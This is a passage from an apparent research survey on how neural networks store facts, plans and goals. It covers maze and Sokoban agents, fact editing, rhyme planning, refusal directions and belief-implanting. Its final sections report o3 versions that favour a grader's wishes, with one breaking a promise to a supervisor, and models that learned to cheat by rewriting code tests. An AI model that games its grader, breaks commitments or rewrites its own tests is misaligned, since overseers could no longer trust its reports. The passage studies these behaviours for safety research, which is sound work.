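The researchers also tried steering the network. They made a "cheese vector" by taking the network's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting its activations for the same maze without cheese.

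Subtracting this vector during later runs made the network much less likely to head for the cheese in a sample of 100 mazes. Further tests suggest that the subtraction hid the cheese from the network rather than weakening a desire for it. In most of the examples the researchers examined, the network behaved just as it did when they removed the cheese from the picture. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the vector represented a desire for cheese, its effect should not depend so closely on where the cheese is.

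Adding the vector did not change how often the network went for the cheese. This, too, is easier to explain if the vector records a location. Strengthening the goal of reaching the cheese should make the network pursue it more often, but repeating information about where the cheese is might change nothing.

A second vector is a better candidate for a goal. The researchers altered a maze so that an open path reached further into the top-right corner, then subtracted the network's activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding the resulting vector to the network's activations made it more likely to go to the corner. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the corner's "priority" and that the vector raises it. But the two mazes had different walls, so the vector may instead carry the information that a path to the corner is open. Subtracting the vector did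 not make the network less likely to go there, which is some evidence against the idea of a priority that can go up or down.

On balance, the cheese channels look more like a stored fact than a stored goal. They mark cheese even when it is well outside the region where it appeared in training, so at least part of the network detects the cheese that the mouse walks past. A failure to see the cheese is therefore unlikely to fully explain why the mouse ignores it. The mouse could still be heading for the corner because of a goal, a habit, or an expectation of reward there regardless of what the picture shows.

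### Varying only what the cheese is worth

None of these interventions changed how much the cheese mattered while leaving its location alone. Researchers could do this by training a new agent in mazes that contain both cheese and a gem, each in a random position. The gem would always give a reward of 5, while the cheese would give 10 in mazes with a blue or green border and 1 in mazes with a red or grey border. The trained agent should usually choose the cheese in blue and green mazes and the gem in red and grey ones.

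The researchers would then run the agent twice on the same maze, changing only the border colour from red to blue. They would copy the activations of the channels that track the cheese from the blue run into the red one. If the mouse still chose the gem, those channels would hold the cheese's location but not its value. If it switched to the cheese, they would also hold something that makes the mouse pursue the cheese.

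A state that holds the cheese's worth should also change in the same way between grey and green borders as between red and blue, since otherwise it might only record a colour. Adding it should send the mouse to the cheese wherever the cheese is, unlike the cheese vector, which worked only near one position.

The original network might have no such state among its activations. The cheese always gave the same reward, so training did not push the network to represent the cheese's value as a quantity that could vary. The preference for cheese might instead be built into the later layers' weights, as a fixed target temperature can be built into a thermostat.

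### Plans in Sokoban agents

More recent studies look at how agents represent the route to a goal. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has no built-in model of the game, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had learned to plan anyway.

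They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square in one of the network's three layers, yet these probes did far better than probes given the puzzle itself. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

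The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets as the agent calculated. The agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate.

They then tried to change the plan. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, and altered the activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to point towards the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way and still solved the puzzle in 98.8 per cent of cases, compared with 27.8 per cent for random changes of a similar size. A similar intervention made it push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent of cases, compared with 4.1 per cent for random changes.

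These activations predict what the agent will do and help cause it to do so, like the intention to be in Paris on Friday in Millikan's example. The intervention seems to have changed the agent's plan but not its goal, since the boxes still ended up on the targets.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that such a plan can be read without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels in a network of the same design and identified 59 that hold parts of the planned route. For example, one channel might be active wherever the agent will later push a box to the right. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of puzzles the agent solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 route channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

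When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels that track the agent's own movement, the agent took a different move of their choice 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for edits based on probes. For box movements, the rates were closer, at 86.3 and 82.5 per cent. They attribute the probes' lower success to the weight the probes also gave to channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

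Their study gives an unusually clear picture of where an agent keeps different kinds of information:

- A few channels mainly record where the targets are, which is a fact about the puzzle.
- Some weights shift activity one square in the direction of a move. These hold knowledge of how moves work, and so form part of a transition model.
- The route channels hold the plan.

The researchers did not find a separate place where the agent stores the goal of getting boxes onto targets. The goal may lie in the weights that start routes at the targets and extend them backwards. If so, putting a false target in the channels that record targets would mislead the agent without changing its goal. Changing the goal would require rewriting the weights so that routes start somewhere else.

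The agent's preference for short routes is not stored as a number either. Longer routes do not have lower activations, even though training penalised the agent 0.1 for every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of that route meet first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They describe the agent as having learned a value function that differs harmlessly from the training reward. The step penalty is not found in the route channels, although an observer could easily conclude from the agent's behaviour that it keeps track of that penalty.

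### Why agents learn the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation occurs only if training is varied enough to produce skills that work in new environments, and some other aim correlates with reward during training but not afterwards. They expect agents to learn such an aim when it is simpler than the intended one or can be achieved more often, as collecting keys can be compared with opening chests.

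*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves that an idealised Bayesian learner trades off a policy's regret against its complexity. With limited experience, the learner may prefer a simple policy that earns less reward, and switch to a more complex one only after more experience. In a small grid world, regret fell in sudden steps while a measure of complexity rose. "Go to the corner" could be one of these simple early policies, which a learner keeps if it rarely sees cheese anywhere else.

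In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) argue that training may fail to rule out a corner-seeking mouse if too few mazes have the cheese elsewhere. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner then has an average return at most α below the best possible. If training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible, it may therefore end with this mouse whenever α ≤ ε. In their experiments with a similar maze, ordinary training produced cheese-seeking mice only once about 10 per cent of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner. In another version, the cheese usually sat on a dish and the mouse could learn to seek the dish instead. There, separating the two in 1 per cent of the mazes was enough.

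Their remedy is to train against an adversary that searches for the mazes where the agent's regret is highest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary chooses more mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The paper proves that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation. In practice, all the versions tested worked in the corner maze when only 1 per cent of the original mazes had the cheese elsewhere, though some failed when such mazes were rarer. With keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best possible return was wrong. The method also needs a reward signal that is correct in the unusual mazes. Nobody has to diagnose the fault to use the method, since more varied mazes should help both a mouse whose goal is the corner and one that expects the cheese there.

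An agent's apparent preference can also come from the way it sees. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate why Langosco's agent chose the yellow gem over the red line. Shrinking the picture for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth. The agent may sometimes have ignored the line because it could not see it.

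Even after Ramanauskas and Şimşek fixed this, most agents preferred the gem. The remaining explanation is how computers represent colour. A yellow pixel has high values for red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line by looking for either. An agent that looks for green will find the yellow gem but not the red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem. Agents that differed only in their random seed could have opposite preferences. Saying that one of these agents wants yellow things and another wants lines would be misleading, because they may only have learned different ways to recognise the same target.

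In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how an agent's training history affects its preferences. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Most of the agents learned one target and then a second. The researchers then tested each agent's choices between two objects, using 276 different pairs. The choices were fairly coherent. When the researchers scored each object based on some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, unlike in Langosco's maze, so neither preference seems to be universal.

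Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises those values until the total reaches a fixed level. Suppose the level is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn:

| | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
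| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| After training on a black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The black cross already has a value of 2 when the second stage begins, so black gains only 1. Black would have gained 2 if the agent had trained on the black cross alone. The agent has learned to pursue black crosses but would still choose a red cross over a black one about 73 per cent of the time.

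The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it predicts the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignores the order of the stages does almost as well, so order seems to explain little of the variation. The model describes which objects an agent will choose, and its values could represent either a stored goal or a stored fact. A high value for red may mean that the agent seeks red objects for their own sake or that it takes red as a sign of reward.

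## Facts, plans and directives inside language models

In the Sokoban network, some channels held facts about the puzzle and others held the plan. Nobody has separated facts from plans this clearly in a language model, but researchers have investigated what a few internal states do, including those that represent recalled facts, words planned in advance and judgments about a request.

### How a transformer stores a fact

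Attention lets a transformer fetch information from the text in front of it. What the model knew beforehand, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, has to come from the weights, and one influential account places it in the feed-forward layers. These alternate with the attention layers and process each token separately. Leaving out some constants, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives their calculation as

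FF(x) = Σᵢ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

x is the list of activations at one token. Each key kᵢ is a list of weights, and its dot product with x measures how well x matches some pattern. The function φ applies a simple rule to that match, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The layer then multiplies the value vᵢ, another list of weights, by the result and adds it to the output. If x is (2, 1) and the keys are (1, 0) and (0, −1), the matches are 2 and −1. φ turns the −1 into 0, so the layer outputs 2v₁. A real layer typically has four times as many key-value pairs as x has numbers.

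*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectures that each key detects a pattern in the text and that the corresponding value represents the words likely to come next. On this account, "Eiffel Tower" matches certain keys, and their values make "Paris" more likely.

A pair like this records what usually follows a pattern and also pushes the model to write it, somewhat like the hen's food call. We would have more reason to call the pair a stored fact about the tower if the model could also use it for other purposes, such as recommending a nearby hotel.

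### Finding and editing a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) looked for the place where a model keeps such a fact, using a method called causal tracing. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) sets out the three runs it needs. For the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", they are:

1. Give the model the sentence and record the probability of "Paris".
2. Add noise to the tokens for "Eiffel Tower" and record the probability again.
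3. Keep the noise, but at one token and one layer put back the activations from the first run.

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, restoring that one state recovers 0.5. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of the states that matter. The 2022 study pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject ("Tower").

To confirm this, the researchers rewrote facts at that place. The standard illustration moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Let W be the matrix whose columns are a layer's values, and m the list of match strengths, so that the layer's output is Wm. As *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains, the editing method, ROME, adds a matrix made from just two lists of numbers:

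W′ = W + a bᵀ

The output becomes Wm + (b · m)a. If b · m is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Louvre, the edit adds the vector a to the output for the Eiffel Tower and doesn't change the output for the Louvre. The editor chooses a so that the model then writes "Rome". These edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, as expected from the tracing. A later method, MEMIT, could change up to 10,000 facts.

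*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested several kinds of edit, including some that reinforced a fact the model already had, and found that tracing results barely predicted which edits would succeed. An edit can apparently override a fact without changing the part of the model that stores it, so a successful edit does not show where the fact was stored.

Edits can also spread too far or not far enough. When the 2022 researchers used ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, every edit took hold, but the model then got nearly 90 per cent of prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong. Editing attention in the late layers led to what they call regurgitation, where a model repeats the new statement without applying it more widely. Under ROME's formula, the edit acts where the text matches b, which is normally where someone mentions the tower. The question "Which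 famous landmarks are in Paris?" might not trigger the edit, so the model could still list the tower.

### If the edited statement were an aim

These methods were built for facts. Chalmers observes that work on AI systems' attitudes has paid little attention to any besides belief and knowledge.

Suppose someone used ROME on the prompt "The assistant's main aim is to save" to change the next word from "time" to "water". By the usual standards, the edit would succeed if the model now produced "water", did so when the prompt was reworded, and still described other people's aims correctly. A model could meet all these standards without ever saving water. In that case, the edit would have stored a false fact about the model's aims.

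Editing an aim would have to work differently from editing a fact. A fact about the Eiffel Tower matters mostly when the tower comes up, but an aim of saving water should affect the model's advice about a garden even if nobody mentions aims. Editing an aim is therefore more like changing the constant b in the thermostat than changing one memory. The editor would also have no single word to make more likely, because the best way to save water depends on the options and on what the model believes about them. A good edit to an aim should change many choices without changing the stored facts, whereas a good edit to a fact changes little else.

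### Rhymes chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and found a state that is closer to an aim. When asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To test whether the model, which writes one word at a time, chose its rhyme in advance or only at the end of the line, the researchers trained a second network to imitate its feed-forward layers using 30 million "features", units that stay inactive most of the time and often respond to one recognisable concept. They then worked backwards from "rabbit" to the features that had contributed to it. Some were active at the newline token between the two lines. Features for the sound of "it" had activated features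 for "rabbit" and "habit" there, before the model wrote any of the second line.

The researchers tested this with several interventions:

- When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words before it to suit.
- When they suppressed both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, the last word changed, but only if they did this at the newline. The same change at other tokens had no effect.
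- When they added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases.

The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" by activating features that prepare for a comparison. So the planned word influenced the words leading up to it as well as the end of the line. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their second network missed some features.

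The planned word passes the test that identified the thermostat's setting, because overwriting it with "green" produces a line that ends in "green". A prediction might pass too, because a language model learns to predict text. If it predicted that the line would end in "green", it would write words that usually lead there. In a system that writes out its own predictions, a prediction of the ending and a plan for it may be the same state.

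The word "rabbit" was a means to a rhyme. The prompt asked for a rhyme, and the model still produced one when the researchers removed "rabbit". This is weak evidence of a separate aim of rhyming, because "habit" was already active as an alternative. Any such aim also didn't stop the model from following a bad plan. When the researchers added the "green" feature after a first line ending in "fall", the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green", which doesn't rhyme.

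### How general the planning is

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, distinguish forward planning from backward planning, which the rabbit example combines. In forward planning, an internal state causes the model to write a particular word later. In backward planning, that state also causes the model to write the words that lead up to that word.

The simplest case is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the noun that follows is "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" reliably. Suppressing that model's features for the coming noun made it choose "an" less often. Multiplying the noun features by five in smaller models corrected many of their mistakes.

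With couplets, by contrast, the largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, and the researchers could steer it to a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the steered lines did not prepare for the new rhyme. The steered model was just as likely to produce that rhyme after the words of its original line as after the words of the steered one. The model therefore showed forward planning but little backward planning.

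Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, are more optimistic. They steered 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from one rhyme to another. Every model responded when they steered it at the last word of the first line. They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill the gap. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line had led towards that rhyme. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal.

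Steering at the last word is poor evidence of planning. That token holds a fact about the poem, such as that the first line ends in "-ain". A model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would use the same fact, so changing it would change the rhyme even if the model had planned nothing. The gap-filling test is better evidence, and it is compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's result if models prepare for a rhyme over only the last few words. In their largest model, a few features seemed to do this, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

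The newline is more informative because it contains no rhyming word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes that could recover the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest model of each of three families. They then replaced one token's activations in every layer with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The table gives the percentage of resulting lines that followed the other poem's rhyme.

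| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. Five of its attention heads carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline, and they account for about 90 per cent of the effect that Ma and Rui got by replacing the newline's activations at the best single layer. In the other models, the information that the probes found made almost no difference to the rhyme. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since the Llama model is more than twice as large. Maar and colleagues likewise found a pronounced effect at the newline in only two models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

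Smaller models seem to improvise. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Its features for "habit" affected only the final word. The same model sometimes planned when writing code. When it was asked to sort a list of pairs by their second item, a feature for the "1" that selects that item was active before the model wrote the comma leading up to the "1". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead.

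Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, also replaced the newline's activations in Gemma 2 2B with those from another poem. The rhyme followed the other poem in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without any intervention. In another experiment, he added a feature for a rhyming word such as "around" at the newline. The model began the next line with that word in 703 of 720 cases, as in "Around the beach he soon found out," and the rhyme didn't change. In a small model, a feature for a word can therefore act as a directive to write the word immediately, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku it acted as a directive to end the line with it.

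### The same word, read and planned

The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues used is also active when the model reads the word "green", in many contexts and even when the word is misspelled, so it is not specific to planning. Similarly, Hanna and Ameisen report that the features in Qwen-3 seem to represent the planned word whether or not the model is planning.

This is a clear case of the same content held in two ways, and a probe for "green" could detect it in both. The two differ in where the feature is active and how later parts of the network use it. When Lindsey and colleagues added the same feature at one token at a time, it changed the end of the line only when added at the newline. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that attend to the first line's last word and the newline throughout the second line, but affect word choice mainly near its end.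 In four examples, replacing those two heads' outputs with their outputs from a steered run reproduced between 59 and 93 per cent of the steering effect.

"Green" is a plan because these heads read from a certain position when the model has to end the line, just as 70 was the thermostat's target because of the wiring downstream. The model may therefore have no label that marks "green" as a plan.

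### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

When a model refuses a dangerous request, it could be using a judgment that the request is harmful, a directive to refuse, or both. Earlier work found a direction in models' activations that controls refusal, and researchers often assumed that it also represented harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the two representations are distinct.

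Researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting markers. Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so the researchers looked at the mistakes to separate harmfulness from refusal. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by harmfulness, so a harmless request resembled other harmless requests even if the model went on to refuse it. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused.

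*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another explanation for the second pattern. The later token might also encode harmfulness but get it wrong, which would explain the model's mistake. The researchers therefore derived a steering direction from each position and added it to the activations for harmless requests. Both directions made the model refuse, so the researchers could not distinguish them by refusals alone.

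Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which judging a request harmful and following a directive to refuse would produce opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer if it could and "No" if it could not. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

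The first result is strong, because a direction that only produced refusals would be unlikely to make a model say "Certainly". The second is weaker, because a push towards refusing might favour the word "No" whether or not the model represented the request as harmful. Repeating the test with a question to which "No" means that the request is harmful would help.

The researchers also found that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. We would expect this if the harmfulness direction describes the request and the refusal direction produces a standard response. The harmfulness state works as a fact about the request, which the model can use both to answer a question and to decide whether to help. The refusal state is a narrow directive. A model with the goal of preventing harm should sometimes warn the user or suggest a safer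 alternative instead of refusing, and nobody has shown that the refusal direction produces such flexible behavior.

### Vectors that carry a task

Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model will usually answer "dirty", although nothing in the prompt names the task. Researchers can extract the task as a function vector. They scramble the examples, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", so that the task is no longer clear. Then they replace the output of one attention head at a time with its average output on intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises. The function vector is the sum of these average outputs over the heads with the largest effects. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) used 20 heads for a model with 8 billion parameters and 100 for one with 70 billion.

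Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model is about to give the opposite of "small", a group of antonym features is active. Replacing these with synonym features taken from an English prompt changed the operation, so the model gave a synonym in English, French and Chinese, though this took six times the features' normal strength. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" changed the word the operation applied to, so the model gave the opposite of "hot".

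A function vector for antonyms can change with the format of the question, which suggests that it isn't the model's concept of an opposite. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested seven relations in four models, presenting each relation as open questions in English, as open questions in another language, and as multiple choice. Function vectors for the same relation were almost unrelated between open questions and multiple choice. The researchers then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format, and added up those outputs to make "concept vectors". The two kinds of vector came from mostly different heads, with no more than four in common among the top 20 of each kind in any model.

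They compared the vectors on prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French. For "salty", Llama-3.1-70B at first gave the beginning of the French translation a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" 2 per cent. The table shows which continuation gained the most percentage points when they added an antonym vector.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
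| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su", which begins the French for "sweet", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector encodes instructions for a particular kind of response, including its language and punctuation, while the concept vector is closer to a description of the relation. But Opiełka and colleagues could steer the model with either, though the function vector usually had the larger effect when the formats matched. The difference between describing and directing is therefore a matter of degree.

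### Goals, plans and triggers

These states can be sorted by what they cause and for how long. None of them is a goal in the stricter sense, in which a system chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to a favoured outcome.

| State | What it brings about | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the Eiffel Tower | "Paris", when the text mentions the tower | Stored fact |
| Harmfulness direction | Different answers about a request, and sometimes a refusal | Fact about the request |
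| "Rabbit" at the newline | A line that leads up to "rabbit" | Short-lived plan |
| Refusal direction | A refusal | Trigger for a response |
| Function vector | One kind of answer in one format | Trigger for a response |

The planned rhyme comes closest to a goal, because the model adjusts several words to reach it. But the plan covers only one line, and the model no longer uses it after writing the rhyming word. The refusal direction and the function vector are less like goals, because each produces its response directly, without intermediate steps that the model must adjust.

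If Claude 3.5 Haiku has an aim of rhyming, that aim is more likely to lie in whatever makes the sound of "it" activate "rabbit" and "habit" when the prompt asks for a couplet. Likewise, an aim of avoiding harm might lie in the connection between the harmfulness judgment and the refusal. These connections depend on the model's weights, so they would persist after the poem or conversation ends, but they could be only habits rather than aims.

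The methods in these studies are poorly suited to settling that, because most of them start from a particular word and trace its causes. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a hidden goal might influence a model's behaviour without producing any one telltale word. They suggest tracing the causes of broader actions instead, such as deciding to make a certain suggestion, but a researcher would first have to find a direction in the activations that stands for that action.

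## Changing a model's beliefs to reveal its goals

A researcher can look for a goal by changing what a model believes and watching what it does, without first finding the activations that represent the goal. An agent that wants to go to the beach should take a different bus if it comes to believe that a different bus goes there. If the agent knows the way but doesn't want to go, the new belief will change only the directions it gives a tourist.

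Revaluation tests on rats work in much the same way. With a language model, it is hard to change one belief without changing anything else. Researchers can now do this fairly well, and have used it to look for the goal of pleasing whatever scores the model's answers, which worries many of them.

### A two-by-two test

Suppose a model writes code. During training, a grader, usually another program, scores its answers. After training, the model works for users. Python offers two ways to build a list, a one-line comprehension and a longer loop, and the choice is mostly a matter of taste. A researcher makes two copies of the model and teaches each copy that the grader scores one form higher and users prefer the other.

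| What drives the model | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting the grader's approval | Comprehensions | Loops |
| Wanting to satisfy users | Loops | Comprehensions |
| A habit of writing comprehensions | Comprehensions | Comprehensions |

Within each column, all three models have learned the same facts about who prefers what. They differ only in how they use those facts.

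A real model may be a mixture. Say it follows the grader on a share g of tasks and users on a share u, and otherwise writes comprehensions at its usual rate h. The two copies then write comprehensions at these rates:

g + (1 − g − u)h when the grader prefers them

u + (1 − g − u)h when users prefer them

The habit contributes equally to both rates, so the difference between them is g − u. If g is 0.5, u is 0.2 and h is 0.6, the rates are 0.68 and 0.38, a gap of 0.3. A model that followed the grader on 30 per cent of tasks and never followed users would have the same gap. The test can therefore show which party has more influence, but not how much either has. A gap of zero could mean that the model follows both equally often or follows neither.

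Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that teaching a model one preference at a time did not work, although it would be simpler to teach only what the grader wants. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned that an EU regulation required comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. A model that wants to serve users could likewise guess their taste from the grader's. Teaching it that users want the opposite of what the grader wants prevents this.

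### How researchers implant a belief

A model can act on a statement in its prompt without accepting it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting with two other ways of giving a model a belief: editing its weights directly and training it on synthetic documents.

To make the documents, the researchers first described a world in which some false claim is true. One of their 24 claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. A language model turned the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text.

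They then checked whether the model used the claim in other work. For example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also warned the model that it had just learned something false, and had a second model argue with it over four turns. Prompted models used the claims but often abandoned them when challenged. Edited models seldom used them. Models trained on documents generally used the claims and kept them when challenged, except for claims that contradict basic knowledge. Letting Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, think for longer made almost no difference.

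Ordinary truth probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false. As a harder test, Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model and trained probes to separate false statements from true ones. These probes caught most of the false claims, but they missed all the invented events from after the model's training data ended and three of the five from shortly before. The probes seemed to rely partly on a resemblance to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have held some claims more as suppositions than as beliefs.

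A model can also believe a claim in one setting and not in another. After learning that gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems, but called it an error when the researchers asked it to criticise a text. The forum post *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief* objects that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that anyone could check. The two-by-two test can still work in that case, because it only requires the model to act on the claim in the tasks the researcher uses for measurement. But a model that states the claim when asked directly may not act on it when writing code.

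### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, applied the two-by-two test to four versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI had saved these versions at different points in a reinforcement-learning run aimed at improving the model's abilities. The run included no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that the public used.

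The beliefs concerned three matters of Python style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors or stop when one occurs. The researchers invented preferences for four authorities: OpenAI's grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law was a control, since a model has little reason to think about it while coding. Combining six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions gave 36 copies of each version. The documents described what the authorities wanted but never showed a model complying, because the copies might have imitated that behavior.

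The researchers measured the gap in log-odds:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the style) − logit(rate when the other authority prefers it)

Here logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)). This scale gives more weight to changes near 0 and 100 per cent, where a rate is close to its limit. For example, a rise from 1 to 5 per cent counts as 1.65, while a rise from 50 to 54 per cent counts as 0.16.

Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the grader's advantage over each of the three other authorities grew between the earliest and latest versions. The researchers put the probability of each increase at 1.000. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, although the gap between users and EU law probably grew too. Results varied by task. The increase was clear on short Python exercises, but the grader's advantage over users probably shrank on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma.

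The probabilities of 1.000 are somewhat overconfident. They account for the limited number of answers but not for variation between rounds of document training, and the researchers trained each copy only once. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rate of comprehensions ranged from 82 to 88 per cent. The spread was modest, but the five runs shared most of their documents.

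Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model needed a certain tool to finish a task, but could get access to it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
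|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In a task where it could falsify regulatory reports, the late version also responded much more than the early one to the grader's supposed wishes. In one example chosen by the researchers, the late version recalled that the leadership would treat any broken commitment as a failure. It then wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?" and broke its promise. This is close to what the two-by-two test is meant to find, because the model considered both facts and acted on the one about the grader.

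To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python exercises, the test identified the right authority for all three. On three other kinds of task, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers blame weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

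They also tested two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had rewarded these models for passing automated tests of their code, and the models had learned to cheat by rewriting the tests. The synthetic documents did not mention this kind of cheating. Even so, the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions was 86 percentage points in the gpt-oss-120b cheater, compared with 33 in the original model. In the Kimi K2.5 cheater, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

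### What else could produce the trend

Later versions of o3 reason at greater length, which gives them more chances to recall the documents. But the trend also appeared among answers of similar length, and in percentages as well as log-odds. All four versions could accurately report what the grader preferred. The late version found the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the difference was similar for every authority.

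Recall during the tasks is harder to rule out as an explanation. The late version mentioned the documents more often in its reasoning, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only answers that correctly recalled at least one authority's preference. The trend remained, but on ten of the 14 kinds of task, this filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early version's answers.

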